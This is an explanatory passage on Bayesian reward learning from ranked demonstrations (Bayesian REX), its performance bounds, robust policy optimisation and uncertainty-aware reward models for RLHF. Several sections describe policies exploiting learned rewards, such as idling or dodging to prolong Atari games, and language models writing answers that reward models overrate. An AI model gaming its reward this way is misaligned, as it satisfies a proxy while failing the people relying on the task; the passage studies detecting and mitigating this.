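All the tasks except autoencoding use a single layer on top of the embedding. This encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, which matters because the final reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's 64 numbers.

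Unlike T-REX, Bayesian REX needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, because the two dynamics tasks use it.

To see what the network had learned, Brown and colleagues plotted the embedding over several demonstrations. In Enduro, some of the numbers rose when the player passed a car and others fell when a car passed the player, both of which change the score. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produced a small spike. Many of the Breakout numbers also changed steadily as the game went on, so they worked as a clock. The temporal-distance task encourages such clocks, and they make it easy for the reward to favour long games over good play. In Space Invaders, images reconstructed from the embedding showed the enemy ships but not the player's, though the researchers think the embedding probably still contained the player's position.

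### What the extra tasks contributed

Brown and colleagues trained the embedding with the ranking loss alone, with the self-supervised tasks alone, and with both. For each embedding, they ran the sampler on the same 12 demonstrations, then trained one policy on the mean of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, reward). The table shows the two policies' average scores, lower score first.

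| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 and 4,276 | 144 and 180 | 5,505 and 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 and 410 | 360 and 367 | 391 and 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 and 479 | 0 and 0 | 135 and 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 671 and 675 | 674 and 683 | 606 and 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,395 and 1,482 | 391 and 396 | 961 and 1,119 |

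The table doesn't separate the mean and MAP rewards because the paper reports them inconsistently. For the combined method, the ablation seems to swap the two columns relative to the main results. In Enduro, the mean reward scores 488 in the main results and 135 in the ablation. The paper's policy evaluations agree with the main results, but its discussion of Enduro agrees with the ablation, so it is unclear which reward a user should train on. The choice matters a great deal in Enduro.

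When the embedding was trained only on the self-supervised tasks, the policies scored below the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, even though the sampler still used all 66 preferences. In Beam Rider, changing only the embedding raised the score from 144 to 5,870.

It is less clear that the self-supervised tasks improve on the ranking loss. Judged by the better of its two scores, the combined method wins in three games, but its lead in Enduro is only 8 points. It does clearly worse in Space Invaders. Its only large gain is in Beam Rider, where the survival reward does nearly as well, so the extra points could come from rewarding survival.

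The 2019 version, which used only the ranking loss, also had a higher best score than the combined method in four of the five games: 420 in Breakout, 570 in Enduro, 967 in Seaquest and 1,440 in Space Invaders. In Beam Rider it fell far behind, with 1,843. The two versions also differ in the prior and in how they scale the weights, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tasks. The main reason for adding those tasks was that Brown and Niekum had found the posterior was poor at ranking other policies in some games, and suspected that the features had overfitted to the preferences. The ablation measures only game scores, so it doesn't show whether the extra tasks fixed that problem.

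### What 66 preferences leave undecided

The 66 preferences can't determine all 64 weights. The paper doesn't discuss this limit, but it follows from the likelihood, which depends on the weights only through their dot products with the differences $\Phi_j - \Phi_i$. All 66 differences are sums of the 11 differences between neighbours in the ranking, so they span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions.

Split the weight vector into a part $u$ that lies in those dimensions and a part $v$ at right angles to them. Then

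$$w^T(\Phi_j - \Phi_i) = u^T(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)$$

and $v$ has no effect on any comparison. The prior's condition on the worst demonstration involves that demonstration's own feature counts, which can add a twelfth dimension. In the other 52, the posterior reflects only the prior. If the sampler can reach a reward function with one set of weights in those dimensions, the reward function with all of their signs reversed has exactly the same posterior probability.

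Suppose the coins-and-jumps game has a third feature, the number of times an enemy hits the player, and the player is hit once in each of the three demonstrations. The third feature then cancels from every comparison. Without the condition on the worst demonstration, the posterior would give equal probability to a reward for being hit and a penalty for it. The condition makes this slightly worse, because it now requires $w_c + 4w_j + w_h \ge 0$, where $w_h$ is the weight on hits, and so favours the reward.

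The undecided part is also large. On average, a random unit vector in 64 dimensions has 52/64, or about 81%, of its squared length in any given 52 of them. When the feature counts are so large that only the order of the returns matters, the preferences restrict the direction of the part in the other 12 dimensions but not its length, so the undecided part still makes up about 81% of the squared length of a typical sampled weight vector.

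Averaging the samples cancels most of the part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undecided, because opposite values of that part are equally likely. The mean reward therefore depends mostly on dimensions that the demonstrations constrain. If a policy behaves very differently from the demonstrations, the undecided part can make its returns vary widely across the samples. This variation is a useful warning that isn't available from a single reward function.

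More varied demonstrations can reduce this uncertainty, since each one adds at most one dimension, but drawing more samples can't. Brown and colleagues used the thousands of snippet pairs only to train the embedding. The pairs don't help the sampler directly, because the likelihood contains only comparisons between full runs.

The results therefore depend heavily on the embedding, which determines which distinctions the 12 demonstrations can reveal. If it omits something important, no choice of weights can put it back. The sampler treats the embedding as correct, so the posterior doesn't include any uncertainty about it. The method also uses the ranking twice, first to train the embedding and then in the likelihood, so the posterior may be narrower than the data justify.

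Bayesian reward models for language models have the same structure. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests one that puts a linear reward on a frozen language-model embedding and approximates the posterior by a normal distribution. The inverse of that distribution's covariance matrix is

$$H = \sum c\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^T + \lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, $c$ is a weight for each comparison and λ is the strength of the prior. In any direction at right angles to all the differences, the sum is zero and only the prior term λ remains. With about 62,000 comparisons in its smallest training set, this model has far more data than Bayesian REX had, but the quality of the embedding still mattered. Methods with a frozen embedding did much better when it came from a model already trained to predict preferences. When it came from a general-purpose model,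 they did worse than methods that adjusted the language model itself.

### How many independent samples?

The 100,000 samples are successive steps of the chain, and neighbouring steps are almost identical. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each of the 64 dimensions turn the weight vector by only about 2.3° per step. If the sampler accepted every proposal, each step would multiply the correlation with the starting weights by about 0.9992, so the correlation would take about 1,270 steps to fall to 37%.

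At that rate, the 195,000 steps after the discarded ones estimate an average in the dimensions that the ranking doesn't constrain only about as precisely as 77 independent draws would. Rejected proposals lower that number further. The chain may do better in the dimensions that the ranking constrains, because it has a smaller range to explore there. In Seaquest, where the steps are ten times as large, the same calculation gives about 7,000 draws before allowing for rejections.

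Brown and colleagues state that their performance bounds assume rapid mixing, meaning that the chain quickly explores the whole posterior. The 2019 paper plots three of the 65 weights over a Breakout chain, and they appear to mix rapidly. But in that version the absolute values of the weights added up to 1, which makes a typical weight vector less than a sixth as long as in the 2020 version. The same random changes therefore turned it further, by about 15° per step, so the plots are weak evidence about the later chain. Running several chains from different random starting points and comparing the results would test mixing directly, and each chain would take about ten minutes on a laptop.

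## What ranked data is worth beside optimal demonstrations

Bayesian REX gets its speed by using ranked demonstrations instead of optimal ones, which could make it less accurate. To test this, Brown and colleagues compared it with Bayesian IRL on grids small enough to solve thousands of times.

### Three tests on small grids

The experiment used 100 random 6-by-6 grids, with four binary features scattered over each. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the weights added up to at most 1. Demonstrations had at most 20 steps, and the discount factor was 0.9. Both methods had access to the features, so Bayesian REX didn't need an embedding.

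For each method, the researchers found the best policy for the mean of the sampled rewards. They measured its *policy loss*, the amount by which its return under the true reward fell short of the best possible return. Returns on these grids lie between −10 and 10, so a loss of 3 is large and a loss of 0.03 hardly matters.

In the poor demonstrations, the agent chose every move at random. The numbered columns give the policy loss for 2 to 30 demonstrations.

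| Data | Method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal runs | Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Random runs, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Random runs | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Optimal runs, ranked above random ones | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Two optimal runs reveal far more about the reward than two ranked random ones. The ranked pair gives a single comparison, which rules out half of the possible directions of the weight vector. An optimal run shows that each of its moves was at least as good as the other three available, even if the best possible play had followed them. A 20-step run therefore gives up to 60 comparisons, and Bayesian IRL uses planning to evaluate the alternatives that nobody demonstrated.

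Five ranked runs contain ten pairs but at most four independent differences in feature counts, which is barely enough to constrain four weights. With ten runs, Bayesian REX and Bayesian IRL performed about equally. Bayesian REX had a tiny lead, but its loss rose from 0.019 to 0.026 in a second test with the same kind of data, so the lead isn't meaningful. With 20 runs, Bayesian REX did slightly better than Bayesian IRL, by 0.006 to 0.009.

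The ranking may be worth more than this test suggests. Ranked random runs also show how bad the bad tiles are, which would matter most if the environment changed, but these policies ran on the same grids as the demonstrations.

### Random runs are uninformative without the ranking

When Bayesian IRL learned from random runs, its loss stayed near 3 no matter how many runs it had. The researchers had set β, which controls how close to optimal the demonstrator is assumed to be, to 50. At that value, a move worth 0.1 less than the best one is about 150 times less likely. The sampler therefore favours rewards that make random runs look almost optimal, and more of these runs only reinforce the mistake.

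A lower β would not have solved the problem. Random moves don't depend on the reward, so these runs contain no information about it without the ranking. Setting β = 0 would describe this demonstrator correctly, but the posterior would then equal the prior. The test therefore shows how much information the ranking adds, but not that Bayesian REX makes better use of the same data.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that Cui and Niekum designed in 2018 to learn from good and bad demonstrations. They took 20 ranked random runs and labelled some from the top as good and the same number from the bottom as bad. The method's lowest loss was 0.843, with two runs in each group, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX. Labelling all 20 runs raised the loss to 2.111, probably because ten random runs then counted as good behaviour.

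### Optimal runs without useful contrasts

In the third test, both methods received optimal runs, and Bayesian REX also received random runs ranked below them. Its loss fell from 0.051 with two optimal runs to 0.034 with 20. Bayesian IRL's loss with 20 optimal runs was 0.009.

Every comparison in this test pairs an optimal run with a random one, so the differences in feature counts all point in roughly the same direction, from average tiles toward the best ones. That is enough to find good tiles, which explains why the loss is low even with two optimal runs. But further pairs mostly provide the same information and reveal little about how the less valuable features compare with each other. The ranked random runs in the first test had more varied differences, and with ten or more of them Bayesian REX did better than it did with optimal runs.

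### When to use which

Bayesian IRL is the better choice when someone can provide a few nearly optimal demonstrations and the task is quick to solve, while Bayesian REX is better when there are many mediocre attempts that someone can rank. On these grids the two methods reached equal performance somewhere between five and ten demonstrations, but that number depends on the grids having four known features. The Atari experiments had only 12 demonstrations to constrain 64 learned features.

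The rankings also came from the true reward, so they contained no errors. A human judge ranking 20 random runs would have to order 190 pairs, and in many of them the two runs would be almost equally bad. The optimal runs were just as idealised, since real experts make mistakes. The grid results therefore compare error-free versions of both kinds of data, and don't show which kind human error would degrade more.

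### Atari scores

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with T-REX and GAIL on Atari, where Bayesian IRL was impractical. Bayesian REX used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, with the true ranking. The table gives average scores over 30 games and labels the mean and most probable rewards as the paper's main results do. The ensemble is five T-REX networks trained on different sets of snippets.

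| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | T-REX ensemble | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 5,925.0 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 253.7 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 281.5 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 1,164.8 | 370.2 |

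With the mean reward, Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and T-REX in three. Of the three wins over T-REX, only the one in Breakout is convincing. In Beam Rider, a survival reward of +1 per step did just as well as Bayesian REX. In Space Invaders, Bayesian REX led T-REX by 86 points, but its scores varied so much from one play to the next that the standard error of its average is about 88.

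Bayesian REX also uses a different embedding from T-REX and leaves out the sigmoid, so its higher scores aren't necessarily due to sampling many rewards. The ensemble, a simpler way to get several reward functions, did slightly better in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but scored zero in Seaquest.

In Enduro, the mean reward led to a score of 487.7 and the most probable reward to only 135.0. There is a good theoretical reason to prefer the mean. If $\bar w$ is the average of the sampled weights and $\Phi_\pi$ holds a policy's expected feature counts, then

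$$\mathbb{E}_w[w^T\Phi_\pi] = \bar w^T\Phi_\pi$$

The best policy for the mean reward therefore also has the highest average return across the sample. The most probable reward is one member of the sample, so it keeps the arbitrary part that averaging mostly cancels. This may explain the gap in Enduro, but luck in policy training could also have contributed. In Beam Rider and Breakout, the most probable reward did slightly better.

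### Does Bayesian IRL still need the inner loop?

In 2020, rankings were the main way to avoid solving the task again for each candidate reward. Several later methods do this with ordinary demonstrations.

AVRIL, the 2021 method that trains a reward network and a Q-value network together, is the fastest. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on three simulated control tasks and on intensive-care records, which contain no reward and allow no experiments. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than five other imitation methods.

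But AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are poor. *Variational* methods like AVRIL fit a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the posterior instead of sampling from it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, the policy derived from AVRIL's mean reward scored −22.

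The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty that ties AVRIL's two networks together. On a 3-by-3 grid, a strength of 0.1 left the posterior almost identical to the prior. At 0.5, the uncertainty nearly disappeared in eight of the nine states.

ValueWalk, the 2024 method by Bajgar and colleagues, keeps MCMC but proposes Q-values instead of rewards. The reward then follows from

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

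where $s'$ is the next state. In the puddle room, moving east from the start is worth 4 in total. The best plan from the wet tile it leads to is worth 5, so the reward for stepping on that tile must be −1. This takes one subtraction and no planning.

The table shows how many seconds ValueWalk and the original PolicyWalk took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. The middle row is PolicyWalk with ValueWalk's more efficient sampler, which uses gradients to make larger moves.

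| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, better sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and the switch to Q-values for the remaining factor of 24. However, sampling the parameters of a Q-value network is still slow. On control tasks such as Lunar Lander, whose state has only eight numbers, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach expert-level performance.

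QVIRL, published in August 2026, combines the two ideas. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with an embedding that determines how strongly Q-values are correlated. A formula converts this distribution into an approximate distribution over rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that on the 8-by-8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. The method's policies scored 71, compared with 75 for ValueWalk.

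QVIRL also works on Atari screens. From 20 nearly optimal demonstrations per game, it averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading method that returns a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740, and behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597. The QVIRL paper calls it the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX learned from pixels in 2020, but it used preferences and froze its embedding before inferring the reward.

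With demonstrations this good, plain cloning gets most of the score, so the main reason to use QVIRL is its measure of uncertainty. This measure is hard to check on Atari, where there is no exact posterior to compare it with. QVIRL did predict held-out expert actions much better than the other methods. But outside small grids, the user has to choose the prior's weight, which affects how uncertain the method appears.

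*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which groups demonstrations from experts with different goals, still describes planning for each sample as the main computational problem. In work on language models, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on AVRIL. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) avoids planning as Bayesian REX does, by using a Bradley–Terry likelihood, but replaces MCMC with a variational approximation.

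Bayesian IRL therefore no longer needs a fast solver, but it still needs competent demonstrations. AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL all assume that the demonstrator usually chooses actions with high Q-values, and the user has to specify how reliably. In tests on small grids, QVIRL did better when this setting slightly underestimated the expert's reliability than when it overestimated it. No setting would let QVIRL learn from the random runs that Bayesian REX used well.

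A learner could also combine both kinds of data, such as two good demonstrations and 20 ranked poor ones. If the two kinds are independent given the reward, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each kind of data. *MAVRL* (2026) uses this rule to learn from several types of feedback, with a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior.

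## Bounding a policy's performance and detecting exploitation of the reward

A policy can score very well on a learned reward but do badly at the task. With only one learned reward, there is nothing to check the policy's score against. A sample of plausible rewards offers a partial check, because a high average score means less if the rewards give the policy widely different scores. In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues use this idea to compute a lower bound that a policy's return should exceed with 95% probability.

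### The 5% lower bound

Let $R^*$ be the true reward, which the learner never observes, and let $D$ be the ranked demonstrations. The problem is to find a number $b$ for a policy π such that

$$\Pr\left(J_{R^*}(\pi) \ge b(\pi, D)\right) \ge 0.95$$

where $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the true reward. Reinforcement learning has a well-studied version of this problem in which the recorded data include the true rewards and the policy that produced the data is usually known. Brown and Niekum point out that neither is available here. The 95% therefore describes the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

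Bayesian REX calculates the bound in three steps:

1. Run the policy many times (100 in the experiments) and average its feature counts to get $\Phi_\pi$.
2. Multiply $\Phi_\pi$ by each sampled weight vector, which gives one return per reward function.
3. Sort the returns and take the one 5% of the way up from the bottom.

In finance, this number is called the value at risk, or 0.05-VaR. With 9,750 sampled weight vectors, it is roughly the 488th lowest return. The second step takes about 624,000 multiplications, so running the policy accounts for almost all the computation.

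The bound applies to the average over runs, so a policy that plays well in nine runs and crashes in the tenth gets no extra penalty for inconsistency. The bound's units are also arbitrary, so a bound of 30 is useful only for comparison with another policy's bound.

### A worked example

The three demonstrations in the coins-and-jumps game left a 90° wedge of possible reward directions. If θ is the angle of a direction, with 0° rewarding only coins and 90° rewarding only jumps, the wedge runs from −26.6° to 63.4°. We assume that every direction in it is equally likely.

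A policy with feature counts (5, 3) has a return of $5\cos\theta + 3\sin\theta$, which averages 5.1 over the wedge. Its returns are lowest near the −26.6° end, where the reward penalizes jumps. The worst 5% of the wedge is the 4.5° nearest that end, so the bound is the return at −22.1°, or 3.5.

Coins and jumps can't be negative, but learned features can, so suppose a second policy has feature counts (12, −9). Its average return is higher, at 7.7, but its lowest returns are at the other end of the wedge, and its return at 58.9° is −1.5. The second policy therefore ranks above the first by average return but below it by the bound.

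### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on four policies, A to D, saved at increasing stages of training on the true reward. They also tested a policy that never acts, because a learned reward that favours long games can score it too highly. The table compares the bounds.

| Game | Steps survived doing nothing | Mean, do-nothing | 5% bound, do-nothing | 5% bounds, A to D |
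|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 |

The do-nothing policy scored zero in every game. In Enduro and Space Invaders, its mean return was already lower than that of all four trained policies, so the bound wasn't needed to identify it as the worst. The mean was misleading in the other three games, and the bound fully corrected the ranking only in Beam Rider.

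In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy's mean of 102.5 was well above policy D's 57.6, but its bound was far below zero. Much of the gap between its mean and its bound comes from the length of its games. The gap is about 0.017 per step for the do-nothing policy and 0.009 for policy D. The uncertainty across the sampled rewards is therefore only about twice as large per step, but the do-nothing policy takes 34 times as many steps.

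In Seaquest, the bound failed completely. At least 95% of the sampled rewards gave the do-nothing policy a return of 842.5 or more, while no trained policy had a mean above 56. The bound can reveal a mistake only if enough of the sampled rewards avoid it. When the researchers added a 3,000-step demonstration of doing nothing, ranked it below the others, and reran the sampler, the do-nothing policy's bound fell to −578.2.

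### A good policy with a bad bound

The Breakout tests also included a policy trained on the most probable sampled reward. It scored 401 but had the lowest bound, −370.2. Someone choosing by the bound would have picked policy D, which scored 41.

The best demonstration scored only 32, so the demonstrations never showed a player breaking the upper rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ranking couldn't rule out a reward for breaking only the lower rows. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is exploiting the reward or that it is doing something new. This is a drawback in a method meant to outperform its demonstrator, which often requires new behaviour.

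New behaviour doesn't always get a low bound, though. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the policies trained on the mean reward had the highest bounds and the highest scores.

In Breakout, adding two ranked runs corrected the evaluations of both the learned policy and the do-nothing policy. The researchers ranked one run by the learned policy above the original 12 demonstrations and one run by the do-nothing policy below them. The learned policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. However, the added runs came from the same two policies that the researchers then re-evaluated. The result shows that a person can correct a mistake after noticing it, but not whether the new posterior would help detect a different exploit.

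### Deliberately bad play and a learned exploit

One of the researchers also played the games in deliberately different ways. In the "adversarial" run of Beam Rider, the researcher moved and fired constantly while trying not to hit anything. In the "pessimal" run, the researcher flew into enemy bullets without shooting.

| Beam Rider run | Mean | 5% bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
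| Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

All four runs lasted 1,000 steps, so the learned reward must have depended on something other than length. But the mean ranks the runs as well as the bound does. The same is true of four runs in Enduro, where the driver in the worst run rammed other cars.

Run length misled the method in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired survived for 938 steps and had a performance bound of 39.0. Another player, who shot only two columns of aliens, scored 315 points but survived for 728 steps and had a bound of 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the three runs in which the player seriously tried to hit aliens had the highest bounds.

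A Beam Rider test used an exploit that an earlier version of Bayesian REX had learned. The policy moved left and right to stay between two of the enemies' firing lanes, which kept it alive without scoring. Over 2,000 steps, it had a bound of 10.2, below the 19.5 of a policy trained on the true score. But a policy trained on the newer Bayesian REX reward had a bound of 38.1, although it scored only 649 points, compared with 2,135 for the policy trained on the true score. Training on a reward tends to find behaviour that this reward overrates, and here the other sampled rewards overrated it too. The bound is therefore least independent when it is used to check policies trained on the learned reward, which are the ones a user most needs to check.

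### What the bound assumes

Brown and colleagues say that the bound is safe only if the features are good, the MCMC chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate.

Missing features are the hardest problem to notice. If the embedding has no feature for the kind of damage a harmful policy does, the sampled rewards may all assign that policy similar values. The researchers leave detecting missing features to future work.

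Poor mixing particularly affects the bound because the bound depends on the tail of the sample. If the chain is equivalent to only about 77 independent draws in the undecided directions, about four of them would fall in the lowest 5%.

Wrong preferences can move the whole posterior away from the true reward. All these tests used rankings based on the true score, so they don't show how the bound would perform with the error rates of human judges.

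### Ensembles and dropout

The paper's appendix compares Bayesian REX with two simpler ways to get a range of predicted returns: the five-network T-REX ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off half of the last layer's weights. The researchers used 50 dropout patterns to get 50 reward functions.

The table counts the games in which each method's bounds passed two tests.

| Method | Do-nothing policy below A to D | A to D in the right order |
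|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Bayesian REX made one small ordering error, in Seaquest, where its bound was 25.4 for policy C and 25.3 for policy D. The ensemble detected the do-nothing policy even in Seaquest, but it seems to have done so partly by rating long games as bad. In Breakout, it ranked the four trained policies in exactly reverse order, with the best and longest-surviving one last. Dropout ordered the trained policies correctly but gave the do-nothing policy a bound of 3,912.4 in Breakout, compared with 28.5 for policy D.

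Neither alternative is clearly worse at detecting exploitation, then, and Bayesian REX's advantage is that it does reasonably well on both tests. The Breakout comparison is also uneven, because the do-nothing runs lasted 7,000 steps in the Bayesian REX test and 99,994 in the other two. Brown and colleagues also object to dropout on theoretical grounds, because its range of predictions doesn't narrow to a single answer as data accumulate, so it may not measure uncertainty about the reward at all.

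### Training a policy to be cautious

The bound evaluates a finished policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives two reasons against training a policy to maximise it. Maximising the bound is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The bound also doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the lowest 4% of returns fell from −10 to −1,000, it wouldn't change.

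Their method, BROIL, uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst 5% of rewards. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J_R(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[J_R(\pi)]$$

where λ runs from 0, for pure caution, to 1, for the average alone. In the coins example, the first policy has a CVaR of 3.3 and the second −2.1. If these were the only two options, BROIL would choose the first for any λ below about 0.68.

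When the states can be listed and the effects of actions are known, BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program. The program's variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return under any sampled reward is a weighted sum of these variables, so thousands of rewards fit into one program. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

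One test concerned a machine that becomes riskier to run as it ages. Running it without replacing parts costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a great deal. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate values lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

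In a second test, a demonstrator avoided red tiles, but the demonstration didn't cover a corner where the shortest way out crosses them. The most cautious policy still took a shortcut across a red tile, because the white tiles might also carry a penalty and the detour crossed more of them. When the researchers measured return relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether. The user therefore has to choose what to be cautious about as well as how cautious to be. The paper states that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

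*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to robots with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Its method, PG-BROIL, evaluates each batch of runs under all the sampled rewards, then gives extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. With λ = 0.8 and a 5% tail, those rewards count six times as much as the others.

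The researchers used Bayesian REX to sample the reward functions, given three to five preferences per task. In the TrashBot task, the agent collects trash and should stay out of a gray area. In the Reacher task, an arm moves to a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration entered.

| Task | Measure | Bayesian REX, mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
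| TrashBot | Steps in the gray area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher | Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, caution made the robot collect more rubbish. The mean reward was about as high for staying in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalised staying in the white area, so a cautious policy had to collect rubbish instead. In Reacher, the sampled weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1, but the mean reward still gave the region a positive weight, so the policy entered it.

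PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in the Atari game Boxing, where no other method scored above 1.7. These are large gains, but the researchers gave the learner two or three well-chosen features per task, so it didn't have to learn an adequate embedding from pixels. For TrashBot and Boxing, they also reported results at the best value of λ, which a user without the true reward couldn't identify. Training became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 in both average return and CVaR.

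### Uncertain reward models for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of a language model's answers, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The language model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. Many reward models end in a linear layer, as the one in Bayesian REX does, so researchers can estimate the uncertainty in that layer's weights in much the same way.

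*RewardUQ* compares four such estimates. One uses a Bayesian linear layer, for which the uncertainty about an answer with embedding $z$ is $\sqrt{z^T H^{-1} z}$, where $H$ is a matrix built from the differences between compared answers. This is large when $z$ points in a direction that few comparisons covered. The other three use an ensemble of small networks on a shared embedding, an ensemble that also adapts the language model's inner layers, and dropout.

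The study tested whether confident predictions about held-out comparisons were correct and whether stated probabilities matched actual frequencies. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the small-network ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Larger models were more overconfident, which reduced the benefit of size. The study left out policy training by design, so it doesn't show which estimate best prevents exploitation.

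Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, so two networks in an ensemble trained on comparisons can make the same prediction for every pair of answers and still give very different scores. This makes the ensemble look more uncertain than it is. *RewardUQ* fixes this with a penalty that keeps each network's scores centred on zero.

Once a developer has an uncertainty estimate, the usual approach is to lower the reward of uncertain answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are special or limiting cases of one formula,

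$$\tilde r = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right]$$

where η controls the caution. A very large η gives the mean of the possible rewards and a very small one gives the lowest. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The variance rule can go wrong when the rewards aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. With η = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives about −3.0, which is lower than any model's score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, and with five members the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The paper is purely theoretical, and its rule works only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

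These penalties apply to single answers, while the Bayesian REX bound applies to a policy's average. If the same uncertain weights score every answer, an overestimate for one answer can offset an underestimate for another. Penalising each answer separately is therefore usually more cautious than bounding the average.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses last-layer uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request. On a two-dimensional test function, the method's final error was 44% lower than that of a standard Bayesian method for learning from preferences. A method like this could help find the extra run to rank in Breakout and Seaquest, where a person had to know which one to use.

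Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did test the effect on policy training. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the last layer's weights would have to move before an answer crossed the average. That distance is

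$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A$ is the answer's reward minus the group average, $h$ is its embedding and $\bar h$ is the average embedding. An answer that is 0.5 above average and 2 away from the average embedding has a distance of 0.25. If it were 10 away, the distance would be only 0.05, and training would give it much less weight.

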